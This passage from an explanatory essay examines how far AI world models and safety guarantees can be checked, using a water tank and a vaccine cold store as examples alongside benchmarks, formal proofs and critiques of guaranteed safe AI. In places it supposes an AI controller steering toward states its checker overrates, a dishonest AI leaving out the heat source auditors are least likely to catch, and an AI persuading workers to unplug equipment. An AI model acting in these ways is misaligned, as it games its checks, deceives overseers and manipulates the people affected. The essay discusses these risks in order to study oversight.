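The verifier can't supply ε, because ε measures the difference between the model and the world. It has to come from observation, or from background knowledge such as rainfall records. Observation alone is slow. To be 95 per cent confident that ε is no more than 0.000001, the factory would have to watch the tank for about three million steps without seeing anything that the model rules out, since

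(1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 = 0.05

That takes about 35 days. The same method would take about 300 years of observation to establish the ε that the factory needs for a year-long guarantee. Even then, the calculation holds only if conditions stay the same, and the engineer can learn very little about autumn from 35 dry days in summer.

Another difficulty arises when the AI system can influence which situations occur. A valve program can't cause a storm, but a program that manages an electricity grid may move the grid into states that engineers have rarely seen. If training rewarded the program for doing well in the world model, the program may favour states where the model's predictions are too optimistic, just as choosing the best of many answers favours those that a checker overrates. The value of ε must hold for the states that the program reaches, so the model's average accuracy on past data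 isn't enough.

One way to deal with this is to calculate a limit on risk that holds whatever the controller does. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) does this for AI agents that use software tools. A filter, called a shield, restricts the agent's actions. The method uses records of past actions and their results to calculate an upper limit on the probability that any controller behind the shield will reach an unsafe state within a given number of steps. The limit holds with a stated level of confidence, because the records may be unrepresentative. The operator can replace the AI model without repeating the calculation.

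This applies the framework's principle that the check should not depend on the producer, with the risk figure coming partly from data. But the method also assumes that every possible outcome of an action lies within a stated set. For the tank, that set might contain only rises of up to 10 litres a second. If it never rained while the factory was collecting its records, every entry would fit this assumption, and the calculated limit would not account for storms.

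## 2024 to 2026: how well AI systems build models of the world

A person or AI system building a model of the factory tank has to think to include rain. Recent results in mathematics show that AI systems have become very good at finding answers when a computer can check each attempt. It is much less clear how well they build models of the world, where no program can check that a model includes everything important.

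### Sixty-eight of Erdős's problems

In 1931 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how small the largest number in a set of positive whole numbers can be if no two of the set's subsets have the same sum. Powers of 2 work, since the 16 subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} have 16 different sums, from 0 to 15. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} does slightly better, because it also has 16 different sums but its largest number is 7. Erdős conjectured that such improvements have a limit, meaning that for some fixed fraction, the largest of n such numbers is always at least that fraction of 2ⁿ. In 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, however small the fraction, some set of n such numbers has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

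Astra did this in a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

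Astra resolved two of the 68 within these limits, and four other models resolved none. Its solution to the 1931 problem didn't count because it cost $405. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra resolved five in all, at a total cost of over $220,000. Epoch made 172 further attempts on 56 of the others, and every attempt failed.

The checker accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement in Epoch's own copy, without extra assumptions. This stops an AI system from redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the result still depends on trusting Lean's core program, the checker and the sealed environment in which it runs.

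Readers must also trust that the Lean statement means what Erdős meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. "If a − b = 0, then a = b" is therefore true of ordinary subtraction but false for natural numbers in Lean, and an AI system could correctly disprove the Lean version. Even a careful reader may find more than one meaning in a problem. In an earlier project, an AI system worked on an Erdős problem that mentions the "density" of a set. It disproved the conjecture under one definition of density and proved it under a second, and the conjecture is still open under a third.

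Contributors to a public library had written 50 of the benchmark's 68 Lean statements. Software drafted the other 18, and Bloom compared each with the original problem. People had also chosen the questions, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures "the ability to solve problems, not to find them". They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says of his own research that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them".

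### What Lean checked in 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They contain claimed solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems in fields from algebra to mathematical physics. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems by the end of that month, many of them in OpenAI's release.

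OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and reported results on roughly 9 per cent of them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company did not release data about which problems were too hard, so outsiders cannot tell what kinds of problem the model is bad at.

Only 127 of the 372 results, about a third, came with Lean proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) later put the share of main results with a Lean version at about 42 per cent. Readers have to check the other proofs themselves, which can be slow because many of the papers are over 100 pages long.

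OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). A formal check catches this kind of mistake, because a step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the step before.

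OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists the corrections by type: proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean version.

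A Lean proof can also differ from the proof in the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow and is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The claimed result was that a smooth flow can break down within a finite time, and OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If he is right, the theorem has been proved, but no computer has checked the argument that people would read in the paper to learn why it is true.

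Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. GPT-5 found other people's published solutions to ten Erdős problems. Bloom's website had not recorded these solutions, and in October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, wrongly claimed that GPT-5 was the first to solve the problems. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten further results, with Lean proofs. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denied.

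These disputes are about the context of discovery and don't affect whether the theorems are true. They matter for judging what an AI system can find unaided, as does the question of who posed the problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the problems, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of the work that Litt finds hardest.

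All of these checks require the proof to be published. At the end of October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles, rests on sound mathematics. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists but has not released it. Everyone else can judge the claim only by how far they trust OpenAI and the committee.

### Finding laws in invented worlds

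A mathematician can state the Navier–Stokes problem before anyone solves it, and a computer can check a proposed solution. A scientist looking for a law of nature has no such statement to work from and no decisive check. Researchers who want to measure how well AI systems find laws therefore invent the laws themselves, so that they know the correct answers.

Shojaee, Nguyen, Meidani and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, set 239 problems of this kind. The system gets a table of numbers, with a description of each column, and has to find the equation that produced them. Famous equations would be a poor test, because a language model may have memorised them. Shojaee and colleagues therefore rearranged some known equations into unfamiliar forms. The average energy of a vibrating object, for instance, is

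E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x²

where m is its mass, x is the size of the vibration, ω is the frequency at which something drives it and ω₀ is the frequency at which it would vibrate by itself. A physics student may know this equation by heart but not recognise it in the form

ω₀ = √(4E/(mx²) − ω²)

For other problems they added invented terms to standard models in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science.

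LLM-SR, one of the methods tested, is a modern relative of BACON. A language model proposes the form of an equation as a short program, and an ordinary numerical method finds the constants that best fit the data. The system keeps the proposals that fit well and gives them back to the model, which proposes variations. Unlike BACON, the language model was trained on physics textbooks, so it can suggest a friction term when the column headings mention a spring.

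In a study by Shojaee and colleagues, the best result was 31.5 per cent of equations correct. They scored the form of each equation separately from how closely it fitted the data, because a wrong equation can fit very well. The study used small language models from 2024 or earlier, so current models would probably do better. It is hard to guess how much better from their progress in mathematics, because there they can train against a proof checker.

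*NewtonBench*, by Zheng, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), lets the system run experiments, whereas in LLM-SRBench it can't ask for more data. It has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, based on altered versions of real laws. For example, the force of gravity might fall with the distance to the power of 1.5 instead of the square. The system chooses the masses and the distance, and a simulator returns the force. If the masses stay the same and the force falls from 8 at a distance of 1 to 1 at a distance of 4, the exponent must be 1.5, because 4 to the power of 1.5 is 8. An inverse-square law would give a force of 0.5 at a distance of 4.

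The best models could often find a law when they could observe it directly. They did much worse when Zheng and colleagues hid it inside a larger system, and small measurement errors also sharply reduced their scores. In the example, if the second reading could be off by 10 per cent in either direction, the exponent could be anywhere between about 1.43 and 1.58. More experiments would narrow the range, but the system has to recognise that they are needed.

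Zheng and colleagues also found that letting a system run its own code could make strong models perform worse. These models began fitting equations too early and settled for one that was good enough, when they should have kept experimenting. This habit would do little harm if a checker could settle whether an equation was right, but in these worlds the system has to decide for itself when it has experimented enough.

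Both benchmarks are easier than real science because the researchers chose the question and supplied a list of variables that included everything the law depends on. No system could fail as the engineer with the tank did, by leaving out a quantity that nobody had listed. The old objection to BACON, that people had supplied the representation, therefore applies to both benchmarks, and a high score on either would not answer it.

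### A world model that rewrites itself

A world model for planning has to predict what follows from each action, whereas an equation describes one regularity. Some researchers use language models to write such a world model as a program. In *WorldCoder*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) describe a system that writes a Python program, tests it against what happens and revises the program when a prediction is wrong. They tried it on simple grid games and on household tasks described in text.

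Suppose that the game is to reach a goal behind a locked door, with a key lying in the first room. One round of the process might go like this:

1. The system tries some actions and records each one, with the situation before and after it.
2. A language model writes a program that takes a situation and an action and predicts the next situation and any reward. Its first version has the player move forward one square unless there is a wall.
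3. The computer runs the program on every recorded step. In one record the player walked into the locked door. The program predicts that the player moves to the door's square, but the record shows that the player stayed put.
4. The language model receives the program and the failed prediction, and adds a rule that locked doors also block movement. The new version agrees with every record.
5. A planner uses the program to search for a series of actions that ends at the goal. It finds none, because nothing in the program opens a door.

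If the program only had to fit the records, the language model could stop here. WorldCoder also requires the program to be optimistic, meaning it must allow some way of obtaining the reward. So the language model adds a guess that a player carrying the key can open the door, which no record supports or contradicts. The planner then finds a plan to fetch the key, open the door and walk to the goal. The player carries it out, and if the door stays shut, the failure becomes a new record and the language model revises the program again.

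This is close to what Popper recommended, except that the system chooses the experiment most relevant to its goal. BACON could never have proposed the guess about the key, but a language model can because it learned what keys are for from millions of pages of text. WorldCoder therefore needed far less experience than systems that learn such games by trial and error alone.

A single long program that models a world gets harder to revise as that world gets more complicated, because a change that fixes one prediction can break another. *PoE-World*, by Piriyakulkij, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2025), splits the model into many small programs called experts. Each expert covers one regularity and gives probabilities for what happens next. The system multiplies these probabilities and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

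Suppose that a player presses "right" next to a wall. One expert says that pressing "right" moves the player with probability 0.9. Another says that a player next to a wall moves into it with probability 0.01. The products are

- moves: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
- stays: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099

After rescaling, the probability that the player moves is 0.009/0.108, or about 8 per cent. Away from walls, the second expert gives both outcomes 0.5, so the probability stays at 0.9. The system also weights each expert by how much it improves predictions of the recorded play, and discards those that contribute little. To add a new regularity, the language model writes another small program and leaves the others unchanged. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used the method to model two Atari video games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, from short recordings of play.

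In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2025) give a language model written rules and examples of play. The model turns these into a program, which a planner uses to choose moves. In nine of ten games, their system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. Four of the games were new, so they can't have been in the model's training data.

People can read a program like this, which makes it much easier to check. An auditor can find the line about locked doors and ask whether it is right. Dalrymple and colleagues rank a model that experts can fully audit at Level 3 and one that nobody can read at Level 1.

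However, people had done much of the modelling in advance. They chose the games, defined success and listed the possible actions. WorldCoder received its grid games as named objects such as keys, doors and walls, and PoE-World used software that had already turned the screen images into a list of objects with positions. Chalmers and colleagues complained in 1992 that artificial intelligence research left out this step. Optimism also would not prompt the language model to add rain to a model of the tank if every record came from a dry day, because the valve program already prevents an overflow on those days. The language model might still add rain because of what it has read about open tanks, but only if the description mentioned that the tank was open.

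### Good orbits and bad gravity

At Level 1, the strongest possible evidence for a world model is a record of correct predictions. Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how strong this evidence is. They simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws and trained a neural network to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. The network became very accurate, including on solar systems outside its training data.

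Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation, or only patterns in the planets' positions like those Kepler's laws describe. They trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. They reasoned that a network organised around Newton's law should learn this quickly and predict forces correctly in new cases, but the network did badly. They then used a program to search for an equation that summarised the forces the network predicted. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program instead found complicated formulas that made no physical sense, with a different formula for each sample of solar systems.

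Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb that work for the task it was trained on but don't carry over to a related one. This matters when people act on a model's predictions, because their actions may create situations unlike those in the data. Suppose a star suddenly lost half its mass while a planet was orbiting it in a circle. Newton's law implies that the planet would escape, because its speed would exactly equal the lighter star's escape velocity. A predictor trained only on closed orbits, which had learned only their shapes, would have no basis for predicting this.

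The network may have failed partly because it had to predict force. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star, since a planet twice as heavy feels twice the force but also needs twice the force to follow the same orbit. Positions alone therefore reveal the planet's acceleration far better than the force on it, much as the well levels fitted both models of the aquifer. Predicting acceleration might have been a fairer test. But the planet's mass doesn't explain why the formulas also got the distance wrong, since the planet's changing speed along its orbit contains that information.

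The experiment shows that accurate predictions don't establish that a neural network has learned a law, even when it is tested on new solar systems that resemble the old ones. It doesn't show that networks can't learn laws. Vafa and colleagues could detect the failure because they had written the simulation and knew the true forces. They had also chosen to give the network positions as data and then test it on force. An engineer with a similar network for an electricity grid has no true law to compare it with. She can still test the network on related tasks and in unusual conditions, but only those she thinks of.

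### When only experts can judge

AI research is a natural test of whether AI systems can solve problems that lack a ready-made check. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which reports two case studies in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

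Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and researchers may be hard on an answer that differs from their own. Still, verifier's law would predict this split between engineering and research. An agent finds out in seconds whether its code runs, but an experiment whose code runs without errors can still fail to answer the question. The human authors had also provided the question, so the agents failed at research even though they didn't have to decide what was worth asking.

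In September 2026, according to Reuters, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, people had chosen what to study and collected at least some of the data before the model contributed anything.

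Laboratory tests can show whether the enzymes work as claimed, which is all that anyone who wants to use them needs to know, but they cannot show who first thought of the enzymes. Settling that would require comparing the group's notebooks with the record of what Claude was told and when. The answer would affect what can be concluded from the case about Claude's ability to find things that people have missed. A factory would rely on that ability if it asked an AI system what else could fill its tank.

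## 2024 to 2026: which parts of a world model can be checked

Whether people can check a world model without trusting its builder depends on which part they are checking. If an AI system suggests that rain could fill the factory's tank, an engineer can check whether the tank has a lid. But if it reports that nothing else could fill the tank, she has nothing in particular to look at. A world model contains both kinds of claim, as well as others that people can settle by measurement or calculation.

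### Six steps in modelling a cold store

Suppose an AI system controls the cooling of a warehouse room full of vaccines, which must stay between 2 and 8 degrees Celsius. To save money, its program turns the compressor off when electricity is expensive and turns it on again when the room's thermometer reaches a set threshold. The compressor then takes 15 minutes to start cooling the room. An engineer or another AI system has to write the world model, which takes six steps.

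| Step | In the cold store | What can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the variables and the level of detail | One temperature for the whole room and one for the air outside | Expert audit, and tests if a missing cause acts during them |
| State the dynamics | With the compressor off, the room warms in proportion to the difference between the two temperatures | Empirical test |
| Fit the parameters | The room warms by 0.05 degrees an hour for each degree of difference | Empirical test |
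| Bound what the model leaves out | All other sources of heat together add at most 2.5 degrees an hour | Empirical test for known sources, nothing for unknown ones |
| Prove the model sound against a deeper theory | The single temperature allows for everything in a detailed model of the room's air | Formal check, if somebody has the detailed model |
| Monitor the model in use | An alarm sounds if the room warms faster than the model allows | Empirical test, for as long as the system runs |

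The parameter is the easiest part to check. When it is 25 degrees outside and 5 degrees inside, the engineer turns off the compressor and measures the room warming at 1 degree an hour. The difference is 20 degrees, so the rate is 1/20 = 0.05 degrees an hour for each degree of difference. Anyone with a thermometer can repeat the measurement, no matter who proposed the figure, and the verifier can use the least favourable value within the margin of error.

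Testing the dynamics takes more thought, because somebody has to think of conditions in which rival models predict different results. Suppose a rival model says the room always warms at 1 degree an hour. On that 25-degree day, the two models are hard to tell apart, because the engineer's model gives rates between 0.85 and 1.15 degrees an hour across the permitted range. On a 32-degree day, the engineer's model gives 1.5 degrees an hour when the room is at 2 degrees, so a test on that day would decide between them.

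Tests can also expose a missing variable. If the room warms too quickly every Tuesday morning, the engineer may discover that Tuesday is delivery day and add the door to her model. But if the sun shines through a skylight onto one shelf for two weeks in June, tests in March won't show it, and the model will leave it out unless an auditor happens to notice the skylight.

A proof of soundness can reveal some mistakes that auditors miss. Suppose a detailed model divides the room's air into thousands of small blocks, and implies that vaccines near the door can be a degree warmer than the thermometer and those near the cooling vent a degree colder. The model with one temperature then fails the check, because some vaccines could be at 9 when the thermometer reads 8. The engineer can repair it by allowing each vial's temperature to be anywhere within a degree of the reading. The proof can't reveal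 the missing skylight, though, because the detailed model omits it too.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs, after a system is approved, that its world model is wrong. If any appear, they say a trustworthy backup should take over, since just switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. The backup could aim to meet a smaller set of safety rules and use a world model that assumes less. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, which leaves the verifier with less to prove.

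A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, calls monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but a guarantee relative to a world model depends on the model being right, and monitoring is one way to check that.

An alarm may sound too late, however. Suppose it sounds because the room is warming at 8 degrees an hour, and the backup cooler needs 15 minutes to start. The room warms by another 2 degrees in that time. If it was at 5 degrees when the alarm sounded, it reaches 7 and the vaccines are fine, but if it was at 6.5, it reaches 8.5, which is too warm. An alarm also responds only to what somebody has chosen to measure. With one thermometer in the room, nobody would notice if the shelf under the skylight got too warm.

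### The case that construction lies beyond checking

A proof checker needs premises, a test needs a prediction, and an auditor needs a statement to question. If nobody has thought of a skylight, the model doesn't mention it, so there is no premise, prediction or statement about it to check. On this argument, whoever builds the model determines what all the later checks can find, so the most important part of the work, thinking of what to include, can't be checked.

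In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds tells proponents of guaranteed safe AI that they haven't solved the problem but have "just moved it around a bit". They would still have to convince him that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He thinks that even if they did, it would be very hard to get models and starting data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* singles out these two critiques as the most substantive on record.

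Dickson's point is stronger for an AI system that can affect people, markets and ecosystems than for a single room, where the engineer needs only one law of heat flow and a few measurements. Threat modelling has the same weakness as world modelling, since a team can list only the threats it thinks of. Threat modelling is still good advice, because the list may include something that belongs in the world model.

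### Who proposed it, and what for?

One reply to the sceptics is that where an idea came from doesn't affect how well it is supported. If the engineer has measured the rate of 0.05 herself, it doesn't matter that an AI system proposed it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses Reichenbach's two contexts to work out when this reply holds for neural networks that nobody can interpret. If scientists treat a network's output as a finding, they need reasons to believe it, and a network whose reasoning they can't follow can't provide those reasons. If the output only leads them to a hypothesis, which they then support in some other way, the network's opacity doesn't matter.

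In his first example, mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They then identified the three inputs that contributed most to its accuracy and used them to formulate a conjecture. When they searched for counterexamples, they found some, so they revised the conjecture and proved the new version without relying on the network.

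The other example is predicting where aftershocks follow an earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. Geophysicists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three quantities related to stress in the rock, which they hadn't thought relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede argues that the improved theory is justified by its own predictions and its agreement with physical principles, so nobody has to know whether the network represents those three quantities internally.

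In 2019 two other researchers, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo, reported that a model with only two fitted parameters predicted aftershocks as well as the network did. This makes the network look less impressive, and they could show it without knowing how the network worked.

Duede's distinction divides the uses of AI in world modelling in the same way. If the engineer uses an AI system to get suggestions, such as checking whether the skylight lets in heat, its role is like that of the knot network, because she can test the suggestion by putting a thermometer on the shelf. If she instead uses an opaque network as the world model, which is Level 1 in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking, she is treating its predictions as findings. Duede thinks a good record on test data isn't enough to justify that by the standards of most sciences.

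An AI system's report that "I have found nothing else that could heat the room" should be treated like the opaque simulator, because the engineer has to rely on how well the system searched and whether it is honest. A dishonest system would leave out the heat source that the auditor was least likely to think of and the tests were least likely to catch. With so little direct evidence, the builder's identity does matter.

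She could ask several teams and AI systems to write models separately and then combine their lists of heat sources. That would protect against one dishonest builder, but not against an oversight they all share. Comparing the model with published ones, as at Level 2, has the same limit.

### Allowing for behaviour without predicting it

A more powerful reply is that a safety proof doesn't need an accurate prediction, only a model that, like a sound abstraction, allows for whatever actually happens. In the cold store, the air outside never exceeds 32 degrees, so the walls let in at most 0.05 × (32 − 2) = 1.5 degrees an hour while the room is in the permitted range. With the 2.5 degrees allowed for everything else, the room can warm by 4 degrees an hour. Since the compressor takes a quarter of an hour to start cooling, the highest safe threshold is

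8 − (4 × 0.25) = 7 degrees

as long as the compressor can remove heat at least as fast as the model lets it in.

The allowance covers heat from sources that nobody has thought of. The engineer may never have considered that a forklift's battery gives off heat, but the proof still holds if the total stays within 2.5 degrees an hour. This addresses the sceptics' objection, because the model accounts for unknown causes without listing them.

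The allowance has to be big enough, though, and raising it lowers the threshold. If the engineer allows for 12 degrees an hour in total, the threshold falls to 5. At 24 degrees an hour it falls to 2, the bottom of the permitted range, so the compressor can never safely stay off. Above 24, no threshold passes. A model in which the temperature can do anything would include everything that really happens, but nobody could use it to prove the vaccines safe.

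Some vaccines are damaged by light as well as heat, and a model of temperatures doesn't limit how much light comes through the skylight. The thermometer might also stick at 4 degrees while the room warms up. However large the allowance for extra heat, somebody still has to choose variables that capture the ways things can go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues want to treat human behaviour in the same way. They doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both readable and highly accurate, so they would have the world model specify a set of actions that each person might take, and the verifier would have to prove safety for all of them. For the cold store, the model could say that a worker may open the door at any time and leave it open for any length of time. The proof would then require a limit on how fast warm air can come in, but no account of the worker's psychology.

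The model is harder to check if the AI system talks to the workers. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would produce such a model of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology. If the set of worker actions includes everything a persuaded worker could do, such as unplugging the compressor, no program passes. If the set is smaller, the engineer needs evidence that no message from the system could persuade a worker to act outside it.

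The commenter who discussed monitoring goes further and calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this cautious kind are feasible. That criticism is too strong for refrigeration, where the engineer can measure how fast the room warms with the door open, but nobody has shown how to do the equivalent for an AI system that can persuade people.

### Putting the model's errors into the guarantee

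Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a guarantee can take account of the chance that the model is wrong. Instead of one world model, the verifier can use several, each with a probability, and add up the risks. Suppose that the engineer gives these probabilities:

| Possibility | Probability that it is right | Chance of spoiling the vaccines in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Her main model | 0.90 | 0.001 |
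| A model in which the insulation has decayed | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Something nobody has thought of | 0.01 | Up to 1 |

The upper limit on the total risk is

(0.90 × 0.001) + (0.09 × 0.01) + (0.01 × 1) = 0.0118

or about 1.2 per cent. More than four-fifths of it comes from the last row. With a better control program and tighter proofs she could bring the first two terms close to zero, but the limit would never fall below 1 per cent.

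AI systems could help with the first two rows. Dalrymple and colleagues describe methods that learn a distribution over models from data and, with enough computation, approach the exact probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. But even the exact probabilities depend on which models the program can express, so more computation doesn't help with the last row.

Past experience might help estimate the risk from causes that a model leaves out. If records covered 200 similar vaccine stores for a year, and two had lost their vaccines to causes that no model had included, 1 per cent would be a reasonable first estimate of the annual risk. Insurers make estimates like this without knowing what will go wrong next. The method needs many similar past cases, which exist for warehouses but not for the first AI system of its kind.

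### If every method rests on assumptions

In reply to critics who say that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that any way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world that could be false. A world model, they add, at least makes those assumptions explicit. They also argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a given specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method.

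Testing doesn't avoid the problem, since testers also have to assume that conditions will stay the same, and may never write that down. But a world model makes explicit only the assumptions its author noticed, so it includes "the room has no skylight" only if somebody has thought about skylights.

Methods also differ greatly in how much they assume. Many vaccine vials carry a label that darkens permanently as it absorbs heat. A nurse who throws away any vial with a dark label protects her patients from heat-damaged vaccine, whatever caused the damage, including a dishonest AI system. She doesn't need a model of the warehouse, but she has to assume that the label darkens at least as fast as the vaccine spoils, which the manufacturer can test in a laboratory. The label doesn't keep the vaccine usable or detect freezing. Still, when a world model is hard to check, looking for a safeguard that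 needs a smaller model may be better than improving the existing one.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that devises complicated plans and carries them out reliably. If an AI system can do that, they argue, it is reasonable to assume that people can create sufficiently accurate world models.

This argument has several gaps. An accurate model might exist only inside a neural network, where people can't read it or check it. A system can also succeed without an accurate long-range model by reacting to events as they happen, much as a driver crosses a city without predicting the traffic. A thief who wants to steal the vaccines needs to know about only one unlocked window, which is the same advantage that attackers have over defenders in software.

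Elsewhere in the paper they give a better reason for optimism. They suggest that a readable world model may be easier to create than a readable AI system that performs well in that world, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They call this an empirical question whose answer may differ between domains. Chess is an unusually favourable example, because people invented the rules and can be sure that the list is complete.

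### The same difficulty for specifications

Even if a world model is accurate, the specification used with it can fail to capture what people want. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses this problem for software written by AI systems. In one example, a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that appeared more than once. A verifier can prove that a program does either of these, but only the user knows which one they meant. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

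Part of the work can still be automated. Lahiri proposes scoring a specification on examples with known answers before anyone writes the program. The specification should accept the correct outputs and reject deliberately altered ones. In one of his cases, GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that none appear twice, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong".

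Suppose the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, so that the right answer is 2, 3. The specification accepts this. Here is what it does with four altered answers:

| Altered answer | Accepted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | No | 5 is not in both lists |
| 2, 2, 3 | No | 2 appears twice |
| 2 | Yes | Nothing requires 3 to be there |
| An empty list | Yes | Nothing requires any element to be there |

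It rejects only half of them. A program that always returned an empty list would meet this specification, and a verifier could prove that it did. Also requiring every shared element to appear in the result fixes this. Across the whole evaluation, the automatic scores showed that the reviewers had mislabelled three specifications and that two others contained copy-and-paste inconsistencies.

These scores depend on which altered answers somebody tries, just as tests of the cold store depend on which day the engineer picks. Lahiri says the alterations should resemble real mistakes by people and AI systems, and that this is hard to achieve.

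The user can help if asked the right questions. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri worked on, has a language model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the improvement is large. However, if every candidate misreads the request in the same way, TiCoder has no disagreement to ask about, and the user never learns of the mistake. Similarly, an engineer who compares several world models won't discover that the skylight is missing if all of them leave it out.

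Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not only practical. He shows that even simplified forms of a task he calls semantic self-verification are NP-complete. This result limits computing time in the worst case, so a faster computer or an easier case might overcome it. Lahiri's difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power, because calculation cannot reveal which list the user wanted.

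### ARIA changes its programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has had to choose which of these problems to fund. In its first thesis, published in February 2024, Dalrymple wanted the AI systems that helped with world models to read physical quantities from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, extract models from scientific papers, and propose new models from data alone.

He also planned to start with problems that mostly avoid the hardest steps. He wanted applications that were "known in principle", with no serious gaps in the scientific understanding or the measurements, and "predictable in principle", so that tiny differences at the start would not swamp the result. The difficulty should be more like "there's just a lot of moving parts". In a field like that, experts already know most of the variables, and tests and audits can check most of the remaining work.

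In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand, which included training AI systems to write world models. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now expected many of the capabilities the programme needed to arrive soon "by default", so a team dedicated to developing them would add much less. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million to the programme's software tools.

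Progress since then has confirmed his view of proofs, as OpenAI's mathematical results show. There is less evidence about world models, because most published tests give the AI system its variables in advance.

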